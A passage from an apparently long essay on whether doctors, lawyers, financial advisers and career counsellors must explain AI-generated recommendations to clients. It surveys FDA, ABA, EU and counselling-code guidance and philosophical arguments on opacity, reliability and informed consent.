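The last condition is the closest thing in American medicine to a legal standard for explaining advice. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that condition. The guidance was issued on 29 January 2026 and replaced a version from three weeks earlier. The FDA lists it as final, but it does not bind developers, who may meet the condition in another way.

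The agency recommends that the software or its labelling give the professional:

- the purpose of the software, and the users and patients it is for;
- the patient information it needs, how to obtain it, and why it is relevant;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, covering the general approach, the data they used and the results of clinical studies;
- for each patient, the relevant details and anything missing or unexpected in the record.

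Software for urgent decisions can't qualify, because the professional wouldn't have time to review anything.

Two examples in the guidance show what the FDA is looking for. One program ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for patients with a similar diagnosis, age and so on. Another ranks treatments for depression in essentially the same way. The cancer program passes because it gives the doctor the full reports of the studies, points out the ones that best match the patient, and shows the basis of the ranking. The depression program fails only because it doesn't supply the full reports or identify the closest matches.

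Software isn't disqualified just because it uses a neural network. The guidance doesn't mention neural networks by name, but it lists "AI/ML techniques" (artificial intelligence and machine learning) among the approaches a developer might summarize for doctors. Under the guidance, developers should give an adequate plain-language account "regardless of the complexity of the software" and whether or not the software is proprietary.

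Much of the recommended information is available even when the system is a black box. Suppose a company trains a network to rank three blood-pressure drugs using a patient's age, kidney test and other medicines. The screen could show the doctor that the company trained the network on the records of 40,000 patients from 12 clinics, that only 4% of them were over 80, that this patient is 84, and that the latest kidney test is missing. The doctor could then see that the ranking deserves less trust than usual without having to follow the network's arithmetic.

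The guidance describes a program that suggests follow-up for an individual patient after a mammogram, using an algorithm "trained on a large dataset of 100,000 cases" from ten sites. The program fails for three reasons. The doctor can't tell which details from the patient's record it considered. The doctor also doesn't learn whether the developers tested it on separate cases, or how those cases varied in breast density, ethnicity and other important respects. Finally, nothing helps the doctor understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

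The company with the blood-pressure network would have to find those variables by testing the network from the outside. It might rerun the network with a normal kidney result and report that a different drug would then have come first. That report would be accurate for this patient and might well be enough. But the company could also supply a chart of Shapley values calculated with a reference person that suits the company, and the guidance doesn't explain how anyone would notice. The guidance describes three programs that pass, but doesn't say that any of them uses a trained network. They rely on practice guidelines, a database of studies, and a comparison of a lung patient's daily steps with those of similar people.

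A neural network can qualify in principle if it works from ordinary medical information, isn't for emergencies, and comes with an explanation of what drove each recommendation. A network that reads X-rays fails the condition on images, so it doesn't qualify even if it comes with heat maps.

If a product fails the independent-review test, the FDA regulates it as a device rather than banning it. The agency has authorized more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them for medical images, and an opaque tool can reach patients this way if there is evidence that it works. In effect, the test subjects software to less government checking when a professional can check it.

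The trade is fair only if professionals do the checking, and Jabbour's experiment with heat maps gives reason to doubt that they will. The FDA warns of automation bias, which includes over-reliance, and notes that some developers may need to test their product on users. But the statute is concerned with what the software is intended to enable, and a developer can intend doctors to review the advice even if few busy doctors do so.

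The test concerns review by doctors, not by patients. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients or their carers counts as a device, however well it explains them, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products. The test also does not require doctors to tell patients what they have reviewed.

### Lawyers: a duty that depends on the decision

The main American guidance for lawyers who use AI is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory. It applies the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most states base their own binding rules, to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or other content.

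Opinion 512 doesn't require lawyers to announce every use of AI, but they must disclose it when a client asks how they did the work or whether they used AI. They must also disclose it unasked in some situations, such as when the system's output will influence a significant decision in the case. The opinion gives the example of using AI to evaluate how a lawsuit is likely to end. Lawyers need the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a system that might learn from it and reveal it to others, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter isn't enough.

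Suppose a client is claiming $100,000 and the other side offers $40,000 to settle. Going to trial would cost the client $20,000, win or lose. An AI system estimates the chance of winning at 70%, so a trial is worth 0.7 × $100,000 − $20,000 = $50,000 on average, and the system recommends rejecting the offer. If the true chance were 55%, a trial would be worth only $35,000 and the client should settle. The advice changes at 60%, so it depends on an estimate that the lawyer didn't make.

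In this case the lawyer should tell the client that the number came from an AI system. Model Rule 1.4 also requires the lawyer to explain the matter "to the extent reasonably necessary" for the client to make an informed decision, normally by discussing the strength of the evidence, the likely defences and the cost of losing. The opinion does not require the lawyer to explain why the system arrived at 70% and not 55%. If the lawyer's own reading of the evidence supports something like 70%, the client may not need that explanation. If the lawyer has no view of their own, "reasonably necessary" could arguably include the system's reasons, but the opinion does not make that argument.

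Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular system can and can't do, and they must check its output to a degree that suits the task. Model Rule 2.1 also requires them to exercise "independent professional judgment". A lawyer has not met that standard if their only explanation for advising a trial is that the computer recommended it.

States have been issuing their own guidance, which mostly applies existing duties to AI. National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) describes a formal opinion that does this and creates no new obligations. On 31 October 2026 the New York State Bar Association approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 96-page document with one guideline on communication, disclosure and consent and another on AI systems authorized to act. One aim is to "ensure that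 legal decisions are in human hands", according to Katz's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (2026).

California may go further and change its binding rules. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* traces the plan to an August 2025 letter from the state's Supreme Court. The first draft would have required a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" regarding any output used for a client, as quoted in LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). This strict version of the duty to defend one's advice would have covered even minor outputs.

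That sentence is not California law. The committee revised its proposals after the first round of comments and approved a second round in June 2026 (Morris, *Supplemental Public Comment*, 2026). The State Bar of California is accepting comments on the amendments until 12 January 2027, according to its *Public Comment* page.

Florida's newest text is also only a proposal. It covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports that under the proposal, agents should never negotiate claims, take depositions (sworn questioning before a trial) or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. Clients should be told when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording them. A Florida Bar committee votes on the proposal in the second week of December 2026, and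 a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

There may eventually be a national rule. In August 2026, a New York City Bar Association committee called for AI provisions in the Model Rules because AI "may assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional legal judgment", according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. That reason again concerns who is responsible for the advice, and a rule based on it would not help a client learn where the 70% came from.

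### Investment advice needs written grounds

Financial advisers had to give reasons for their advice long before they used AI. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires a firm that advises an ordinary investor to provide a written statement before the transaction. The statement must specify the advice and how it "meets the preferences, objectives and other characteristics" of that client. Of the duties in this section, this one comes closest to requiring advisers to explain each recommendation to the person who receives it.

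But the code requires a justification for the advice, which may differ from the system's actual reason for giving it. Suppose a system recommends that a 58-year-old client put €20,000 into a bond fund. The firm might write that the fund suits the client because they plan to retire in seven years, can't afford a large loss and want a steady income. All of this could be true even if the system picked the fund because customers with similar accounts had bought it, or because it earns the firm a higher fee. The client could check the advice against their own circumstances, which is very useful, but still wouldn't know why the system chose this fund over a dozen equally suitable ones.

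Under the detailed EU rules, a firm's duty to assess suitability "shall not be reduced by the use of an electronic system" in making the recommendation. In a May 2024 statement on AI, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, said it expects firms to be open with clients about the role of AI in investment decisions. It holds a firm's management responsible for those decisions whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA's guidelines on suitability also say that firms giving automated advice should tell clients how far humans are involved and what information the advice is based on.

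The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest requires American brokers to have a "reasonable basis to believe" that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises brokers, reminded them in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A broker whose only reason for a recommendation is that the software made it will struggle to show a reasonable basis. However, the rule concerns the broker's reasons, which can differ from the factors that led the software to produce the recommendation.

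### Counsellors and career advisers

Counselling codes address Lena's question more directly than most because they have covered tests and scores for decades. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code gives clients the right to know their assessment results, the interpretations made, and "the bases for counselors' conclusions and recommendations". The National Career Development Association, the main American body for career advisers, modelled its 2015 code on the 2014 one and gives career clients a matching right.

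If Lena's adviser worked under either code, Lena could ask for the basis of the recommendation and expect an answer. But the clause is written as if the professional drew the conclusion. An adviser who weighed her 90 together with her volunteering and her bad back has a basis to share, while one who merely passed on the score has only the score. Both codes were written before chatbots, and neither settles whether "the tool gave you 90" is a sufficient basis in the second case.

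The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to take reasonable steps to see that people receive an explanation of their test results, even if an automated service did the scoring and interpretation. In context, this requires explaining what a result means. A psychologist could explain Lena's result by telling her how many former clients with similar scores had stayed in nursing, without saying what produced the result. Under the code, psychologists also "retain responsibility" for how they apply and interpret machine-scored tests.

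In 2025 the same association published guidance on AI for psychologists who provide health services. It tells them to obtain informed consent by clearly communicating an AI tool's purpose, use, benefits and risks. They remain responsible for the final decision and should not follow AI recommendations blindly. The guidance sets no standard for explaining a particular output to a client.

Under the 2017 ethical guidelines of the International Association for Educational and Vocational Guidance, members should inform clients about the purposes and techniques of the guidance they provide. A matching tool is surely one of these techniques, so an adviser who uses one should at least mention it. The guidelines don't specify how much detail a client should get about the tool's inner workings.

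In CareerWise's *Consent, access and more*, published in Canada in 2025, the careers manager Andrew Bassingthwaighte writes that existing codes "may not fully address the nuanced dilemmas" that AI creates. He bases his advice on informed consent, saying that advisers should explain in plain language where AI is used, from job matching to application screening, and teach clients to question the recommendations and rejections they get. He also admits that many advisers may not fully understand how these systems process a client's data. This is a serious obstacle, because an adviser needs to know roughly how a tool works to give even a general explanation.

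The Swedish guidance association discussed the subject in a webinar in March 2026. *Ethics AI and digitalisation in career guidance* (Cao, 2026) reports that many participants wanted practical guidance, ethical frameworks and more confidence in judging AI output, rather than permission to use AI. Cao, a study counsellor, argues that ethics in guidance can't be a checklist. That describes the work fairly, but it offers little to an adviser with a client waiting for an answer, and the participants seem to have wanted something more definite.

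The codes also assume that the adviser chooses the tool. In Euroguidance's *AI Gives Clients What They Want but Not Always What They Need*, Tillmann Grüneberg, a career counsellor and professor, describes AI as potentially "an invisible third party" in the conversation. He surveyed 128 upper secondary students and found that about half had already used AI, usually ChatGPT, for career questions. They mostly asked about courses, salaries and applications, and less often about which career would suit them.

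If Lena arrives already convinced by a chatbot, her adviser has used no AI and has nothing to disclose. The adviser may not know that her enthusiasm came from a chatbot unless they ask. For the medical version of this situation, the AMA's policy is that doctors should be ready to counsel patients on the limits of advice from AI. The careers and counselling codes described here have no equivalent, although their general duties of competence and care for the client suggest a similar duty.

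### The four duties side by side

The table lists what each profession's main texts require. "Silent" means the texts contain no such duty to the client, though a general duty might be stretched to cover it.

| Texts | Say that AI played a part | Explain how it works in general | Explain this recommendation | Defend the advice oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA policies | To the doctor, the patient or both | Developers should tell the doctor or hospital | The tool should explain itself to a qualified person; insurers should explain refusals to patients | Yes, a physician able to do the work without AI |
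| ABA Opinion 512 and Model Rules | If the client asks, or the output will influence a significant decision | Lawyers must understand the tool; mostly silent on teaching the client | Silent | Yes |
| EU investment rules and ESMA | Yes | In part: the role of AI and the information used | The firm must state why the advice suits the client, but not why the system chose it | Yes, in writing |
| American Psychological Association | Yes | Purpose, benefits and risks | What a result means, but not what caused it | Yes |
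| American Counseling Association, 2014 code | Silent on AI by name | The intended use of tests | The basis of the counsellor's own recommendation | Yes |

Every profession requires advisers to be able to justify their advice, but none clearly requires them to tell clients what caused an AI system to recommend one thing over another. This is probably because professional codes developed when advisers did their own thinking. A doctor's or lawyer's reasons for their advice were also largely what caused it, so a single duty to give reasons covered both the justification and the cause.

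The duty to defend the advice should catch some bad recommendations even if the tool stays opaque. An adviser who has to justify nursing to Lena in person must look at her answers, notice that nobody asked about her back, and form an opinion. The duty works less well when the system is more accurate than the adviser, as GPT-4 was in Spitzer's experiment. A radiologist in that experiment who accepted only the diagnoses they could have defended unaided would sometimes have rejected a correct one.

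## Whether advice that nobody can fully explain breaches a duty of openness

Professional codes expect advisers to take responsibility for their advice, including advice that came from an AI system whose workings they can't inspect. Some philosophers and lawyers think this is impossible, and that anyone who passes on unexplained AI advice breaches a duty of openness, the obligation to tell people what they need to know to decide. Others reply that professionals have always given good advice on grounds they couldn't explain.

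### The argument for a conflict

The case for a breach has four steps:

1. An adviser owes the client the basis of the advice.
2. If the adviser relies on an AI system, the system's output is part of that basis.
3. Nobody can give the reasons for that output.
4. So the adviser can't meet the duty.

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch make a similar argument about medicine. They assume AI systems will eventually be more accurate than any doctor. A doctor who knows of a better source ought to follow it, just as a general practitioner follows a specialist's reading of a scan. But doctors are also supposed to share information with patients and make decisions with them. A doctor who follows an AI system that gives no reasons has none to share.

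Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient called Mary. A network that draws on hundreds of facts about her gives her a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can only reply that the network is usually right. In a second version, the system ranks surgical removal of both breasts far above chemotherapy and a hormonal treatment. The doctor can explain the side effects of all three, but can't tell Mary why the hormonal treatment, which she strongly prefers, ranks so low. They conclude that she can't make a fully informed choice. They admit that these are extreme cases and that many medical systems will be less opaque.

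*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues from the American Medical Association's ethics code that doctors should not simply adopt what a black box recommends. Doctors owe patients effective care that respects their dignity and autonomy, and the paper argues that this requires being able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation.

In *Artificial Professional Advice*, the law professor Claudia Haupt distinguishes information from the knowledge that clients pay for. Anyone can look up symptoms on a website, but a professional can interpret what the website says and apply it to one person's problem. By that standard, an adviser who reads out Lena's 90 has given her information but not yet advice. Haupt doesn't think opaque systems are incompatible with professional advice, though. In her view, existing duties of care, loyalty and competence can govern most uses of AI as long as a professional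 remains between the system and the patient. The hardest case is a system that learns from data and advises patients directly.

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which covers adapting to the rules as well as speaking up for oneself. In an interview with Stanford, she said that people who get no reasons have no basis to object. Her argument concerns institutions that have power over people who can't simply leave. Lena can ignore her adviser, so the argument gives her only a weak claim to know why she scored 90. The client whose 58 for plumbing fell below the job centre's funding threshold has a much stronger claim.

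Even there, the right is disputed. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can give the kind of explanation people want, and would judge the systems by their outcomes. Judging outcomes would help a regulator decide whether the job centre should use the tool, but it would do little for the client with 58, who wants to know whether the tool made a mistake about them.

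### How much of the basis an adviser owes

The four steps rely on the unstated assumption that an adviser who owes someone the basis of the advice also owes the reasons behind every part of that basis. Doctors don't normally accept this. A doctor who recommends a drug because of a blood test tells the patient the result, and few patients would feel deceived if the doctor couldn't explain the chemistry.

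Bjerring and Busch reply that somebody can explain the blood test, even if the patient's own doctor can't, whereas nobody can explain the network. This difference matters even though the patient will never meet the expert, because chemists who understand a test can warn doctors that a vitamin supplement will distort it. People have to discover similar failures in the network by trial and error, and some patients may be harmed first.

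The philosopher Alex John London made a more direct challenge in 2019, arguing that medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanism nobody knows, and that careful testing is usually a better guide than theory. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly why it steadies people's moods. Relying on plausible explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this made a recurrence less likely, until trials showed that they were wrong.

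Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable. They found no consensus and no trend over time. London was the leading figure among those who say it need not be, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi among those who say it must. Floridi wants to add a principle of explicability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice). Blackman and Veerapen side mostly with London. They point out that doctors sometimes diagnose an illness as idiopathic, meaning its cause is unknown, or diagnose it by ruling out everything else. They found no literature arguing that these patients are unable to give informed consent to treatment.

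These comparisons are better at defending advice when nobody knows how a treatment works than when nobody knows why it was chosen for a particular patient. A psychiatrist can't say how lithium works, but can say why this patient should take it: the diagnosis is bipolar disorder, trials showed a benefit, and the patient's kidneys are healthy. When a black box picks the treatment, nobody can explain the choice itself. A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen makes this point, noting that a doctor might decide against lithium for a patient whose age or ethnicity was rare in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can also compare a patient with the people in a system's training data. That is a good answer if the company discloses who those people were, but the comparison still doesn't show the doctor which facts about this patient led to the recommendation.

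### What a trial can't tell Mary

A drug trial measures average benefit, but advice has to fit one person's aims. Suppose that of 100 women like Mary, 80 are free of cancer five years after surgery and 70 after hormonal treatment. Mary gives 100 points to being free of cancer and none to its return, and subtracts *c* points for losing her breasts, a number no trial can measure. Surgery is then worth 80 − *c* to her and hormonal treatment 70, so she should choose surgery only if *c* is less than 10.

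Even a complete explanation of the network could not settle how much Mary would give up for a ten-point improvement. London's supporters can fairly say that all statistics have this limit, including those that everyone understands. Besides accurate predictions, Mary needs a conversation about that trade-off. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) rightly say in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* that a treatment decision must fit the patient's values, and that the patient must be able to see that it does. They worry that a black box makes this hard because it gives no rationale to compare with those values. The danger is greatest when a system recommends a treatment without separating its forecast from its criteria for success. If Mary sees the 80 and the 70, she can judge for herself whether the difference is worth what she would give up.

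She might still ask whether 80 and 70 are the right numbers for her. Critics in Blackman and Veerapen's review say that drug trials are a better guide than tests of AI systems, because a drug's effects often carry over to new settings while an AI system can fail in another hospital in the same city. In Thailand, a system for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many photographs that clinics took in poor light. That is a good reason to test a system again wherever people use it, but a weaker reason to demand explanations, since the staff could see that the photographs were bad without knowing anything about the network.

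### Trust based on reliability

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, set out when a doctor may believe a system without understanding it. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. The doctor is justified in trusting a dose if the program reliably produces correct ones, and four kinds of evidence can establish that:

- Developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experiments.
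- The results don't depend on arbitrary features of the model.
- Programs built in a similar way have a good record.
- Experts in the field have examined it and endorse its use.

*The Allure of Simplicity* describes this approach as a demand for consistency, because it holds AI to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation software would add as much as people hope. If a second program produces a heat map to explain the first, the doctor has to trust the second program too. They accept that such software can provide further evidence of reliability.

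The value of a track record depends on which clients it covers. Suppose Lena's tool is right about 900 of 1,000 clients. It is right about 874 of the 950 who are school leavers (92%), but only 26 of the 50 who are changing career in their thirties (52%). The company can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, but for career changers like Lena the tool is little better than a coin toss. Her adviser can find this out from the figures for career changers, without an explanation of the tool's advice.

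However, accuracy figures for a group can't show an adviser how to handle one person's unusual circumstances. No company will have tested its tool on a useful number of 34-year-old shop workers with biology, volunteering experience and a bad back. If the adviser knows about the bad back but can't tell whether the advice accounts for it, they have to guess how far to adjust the advice, even if the tool has excellent accuracy figures for career changers. A short reason would help, even if it covered only the bad back.

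Durán and Jongsma themselves say that being justified in believing a result doesn't justify acting on it. They give the example of a system that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would start antibiotics straight away, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Suppose two doctors accept the system's estimate that a baby has a 15% risk. They could still disagree about treatment, because a doctor who thinks a missed infection is nine times as bad as needless antibiotics should treat at any risk above 10%, while one who thinks it is four times as bad should treat only above 20%.

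### "Nobody can give the reasons"

Engineers can give some of the reasons for an AI system's output, though nobody can give all of them for a large network. For example, they can rerun a model with one fact changed and report truthfully what happened. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand how a system behaves and justify decisions they base on it. An adviser who owes a client only the reasons that would matter to that client may sometimes be able to provide them.

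Bjerring and Busch raise a different difficulty, which better technology might not solve. Suppose researchers did extract the combination of facts behind Mary's 92%, and it consisted of her education, her distance from work, how much coffee she drinks, her hair colour and her holidays in Italy. The explanation would be faithful, but she could hardly use it to think about her illness. It might still be useful, because a doctor who saw hair colour on the list would have a reason to ask for more tests before anyone operated.

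### Human advisers misreport their reasons too

The argument for a conflict assumes that human advisers can explain their advice better, which psychologists have given reasons to doubt. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked directly whether it had mattered, almost everyone said no.

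*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a later experiment in which researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice, but in some trials they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they readily explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

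It seems unfair to reject a machine for lacking true reasons when a careers adviser can invent reasons after the fact. Zerilli and colleagues object to this double standard. According to Durán and Jongsma, Zerilli's group rejects the assumption that people can effectively inspect human decisions, and sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard of transparency. People generally accept a human decision-maker's explanation after the event.

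One answer is that we can question people. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* grants that the brain is a black box and that people easily rationalize their decisions, but notes that a patient can ask a doctor about the parts that matter to them. This answer is weaker now that Lena can question a chatbot for as long as she likes. But she may not get an adviser who faces consequences for the answer. If a human adviser tells her that nurses need biology, and she finds a nursing course that doesn't require it, the adviser has to withdraw the reason or defend it, and may have to answer for the advice to an employer or a professional body. So a human adviser's stated reasons are useful even when they describe the adviser's actual thinking poorly, because other people can hold the adviser to them.

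The experiments also concern quick choices about stockings and faces. A lawyer who works through a contract clause by clause leaves notes that a colleague can check without relying on the lawyer's introspection. People are probably least reliable when explaining first impressions, such as an adviser's immediate sense that Lena would make a good nurse.

There is also good reason to test a machine more strictly than a person. If one adviser distrusts career changers, that adviser's clients suffer, but other advisers may not share that distrust. A tool with the same fault repeats it at every job centre that uses it. This is a reason to test the tool more before anyone relies on it, rather than to explain each score more fully.

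Anyone who demands that a machine reveal every cause of its output is therefore applying a double standard. But an adviser still needs to have reasons that someone can question. The psychological findings could equally justify stricter rules for people, such as requiring advisers to write down their reasons before they learn what the client hopes to hear.

### What it costs to refuse accurate help

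A strict duty to explain would rule out some very good advice. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the 21 doctors diagnosed 19.9% of the 304 cases, but they had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. They were also generalists, and a hospital would usually have sent cases this difficult to specialists.

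The gap would probably be smaller in practice, but it could still matter a great deal. Suppose doctors who could consult books and specialists correctly diagnosed 60 of every 100 such patients, and the system correctly diagnosed 85. A hospital that refused to use the system because nobody could explain it would then misdiagnose 25 more patients in every 100. The duty of openness exists to help people decide well, and a wrong diagnosis undermines their decisions however clearly a doctor explains it.

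Opacity also does the least harm in tasks like diagnosis, because doctors can often check the answer. If the system suggests a rare infection that nobody had considered, the doctor can order a test for it. A positive result gives the doctor an ordinary medical reason to offer the patient, and how the system arrived at the suggestion no longer matters much. But no test today can confirm Mary's 92%, because it concerns a cancer she doesn't have yet.

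Accuracy doesn't automatically improve patients' health, either. Critics in Blackman and Veerapen's review point out that people respond differently to a system's output than to their own judgement, so doctors may misuse even a very accurate system. The Microsoft figures show how the system can perform when it works through a case on its own. A hospital would have to measure separately what happens to patients when doctors use the system.

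Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that requiring explanations can never improve the best available accuracy. Explainable systems are a subset of all possible systems, and the best member of a subset can't beat the best member of the whole set. This is true, but the two could be equally accurate, as Rudin expects for many tasks. The argument also concerns the best systems that could exist, while hospitals have to choose from those that companies have built. Among these, a readable model whose faults someone has found and repaired may do better than a black box with unnoticed faults.

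The possible harm from acting on a recommendation also matters. *The ethics of non-explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), an overview for nurses, describes an invented nurse whose tool flags a patient as likely to develop pressure sores, although the patient seems stable. The nurse can't say why, but turns the patient more often and checks her skin, and finds early signs of damage a few days later. If the tool had been wrong, the patient would have lost a little sleep, but the same kind of unexplained warning would not be enough evidence for removing both breasts.

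Bjerring and Busch's doctor, who can follow the system without reasons or ignore it, can also tell the patient about the conflict. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* argues that patients should decide whether and how their care involves such a system. If accuracy alone settles the matter, patients may end up deferring to a machine as they once deferred to doctors. The paper describes patients who accept a system they know to be opaque as consenting to "uninformed consent". This seems reasonable when the patient has a real alternative, but less convincing when the alternative is a doctor who is far more likely to be wrong. The paper also suggests that patients who consent in this way accept some responsibility for bad outcomes, which hospitals could use as an excuse.

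### Making advice open to challenge

Some researchers would put less effort into explaining advice and more into letting people challenge it. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020) makes this case for professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A typical explanation is a fixed message that the user accepts or rejects, and any complaint goes through a separate procedure. A contestable system would let users question and correct it while they work. They could change the inputs, see how the output changes, set thresholds and record disagreements that developers use to improve the system.

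The chapter takes some of its design principles from Hirsch and colleagues, who worked on a system for assessing psychotherapists. They recommended introducing such a system in stages with expert users, letting users trace a score back to what produced it, and watching for misuse, such as managers treating the scores as a crude measure of performance.

A contestable tool might work like this for Lena. She objects that nursing involves lifting and that she has a bad back. Her adviser finds that the tool has no question about this, so the adviser records the objection, disregards the 90 for jobs that involve lifting, and reconsiders the other occupations. Six months later, the company sees that 200 advisers have recorded the same objection and adds a question on physical limits. Lena and later clients get better advice, even though nobody has explained the 90.

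It worked because Lena knew something relevant that the tool didn't. If the tool had marked her down for office work because of an answer she would never suspect, she wouldn't have known what to challenge. Vredenburgh's point that people who aren't given reasons have no basis to object applies here too. Hirsch and colleagues' own principles include tracing a score to its sources, which is a form of explanation. Openness to challenge therefore reduces how much a system has to explain, but it can't replace explanation altogether.

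It also matters who wins a disagreement. If the physicians in Microsoft's study had overruled the system every time they disagreed with it, they would have been right 19.9% of the time, the same as without it. A further test, rather than the doctor's rank, should settle a factual dispute. But when Mary says she would rather accept a higher risk than lose her breasts, no test is relevant, and her preference should prevail.

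### Which duties survive

The argument that advice nobody can fully explain conflicts with a duty of openness does not hold in every case, because people can often decide well without knowing the reasons behind every piece of evidence. But clients do lose something when advice can't be fully explained, and how much they lose depends on whether the choice rests on facts or on their own values.

Most of the duty of openness doesn't depend on understanding the system. An adviser can still be honest about where a recommendation came from, how often such recommendations are wrong for people like the client, what the alternatives are and what each would involve. Durán and Jongsma likewise think that a system that offers only one treatment harms patients' autonomy more than a system that nobody can see into. They want systems to rank several suitable options and doctors to explain what each would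 mean for the patient. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, also argues that rigorous validation can do much to provide the explainability that autonomy requires. If anything, the duty not to mislead becomes stricter, because an adviser with no true reason to offer will be tempted to make one up.

An adviser can't honestly promise to explain why the system preferred this option for this person, or promise that it weighed the right things. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* noted in 2020 that ethicists hadn't agreed whether doctors must disclose that they used an opaque system. On the arguments above, doctors should disclose it whenever the patient might reasonably decide differently if they knew that nobody can give the system's full reasons. Mary might, because she is facing surgery on the strength of a ranking, but a patient with a suspected infection that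 a blood test will confirm by the evening probably wouldn't.

When a choice depends on a fact, such as which disease a patient has, good evidence that the AI system is reliable can replace an explanation. This works best when the evidence comes from people similar to the client and someone can check the answer before acting on it. The adviser remains responsible for knowing about anything unusual about the client that the evidence doesn't cover.

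When a choice depends on values, reliability can't do this, because there may be no correct answer for the system to give. The adviser still has the full duty to help the client weigh the options, and providing a ranking doesn't fulfil it. Most real choices involve both facts and values. The tool may predict better than Lena's adviser whether she would still be a nurse in three years, but she has to decide whether she wants a life of night shifts. The score of 90 may also hide a value judgement, since the company chose to count staying for three years as success, and some people stay in jobs they dislike because they have a mortgage. Her adviser can ask the company about that choice even if nobody can explain how the network produced the score. If the company won't say what the score predicts, the adviser doesn't know what the 90 means and shouldn't use it as a reason to recommend nursing.

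## What to tell the person advised

Even if the company tells Lena's adviser what its scores predict, the adviser still has to decide how much weight to give the 90 and what to say about it. Well-meaning advisers can easily mislead a client by mixing up the tool's recommendation, what anyone knows about how the tool produced it, and their own opinion. Following a fixed order of steps helps, and the first steps come before Lena arrives. The example below uses the smaller tool, whose only inputs are science grades, care experience and living near a training hospital, because the adviser can rerun it.

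### Before using the tool

The adviser should ask the company whom it tested the tool on, and how many of those people were like the client. Suppose this tool has the same record as the first one, right 90% of the time overall but only 52% of the time for career changers in their thirties. The 52% comes from just 50 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 66%. Results from smaller groups are even less reliable. A tool that is wrong about one career changer in four would still get ten out of ten right about 6% of the time.

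If the company has no such figures, the job centre may be able to produce some. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, mentions "silent" testing, in which a hospital tries a system on its own patients before anyone acts on the results. A job centre could score clients from three years ago and compare the scores with what happened to those clients, though it would learn only about occupations they entered.

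The adviser should then write down their own suggestions before looking at any scores. This guards against the tool's influence and lets the adviser truthfully tell Lena what they thought beforehand.

If the tool is a chatbot, the adviser should tell Lena before typing in her details, so that she can refuse. CareerWise warns that chatbot companies may store the conversations and documents of logged-in users, and suggests turning off data collection in the settings.

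### When to set the recommendation aside

An adviser should leave the tool's recommendation out of the advice in any of these cases:

- The tool has no test record for clients like this one, or a poor one. The adviser then has no reason to think the score is better than a guess.
- Nothing except the score supports the advice. A score with a strong record can justify a blood test or a day on a hospital ward, but an operation or a three-year course needs some independent support, because this client may be an exception.
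- The choice depends on values that nobody gave the tool. If Lena mainly wants her evenings at home and no question covered that, the 90 doesn't help with what she is trying to decide.

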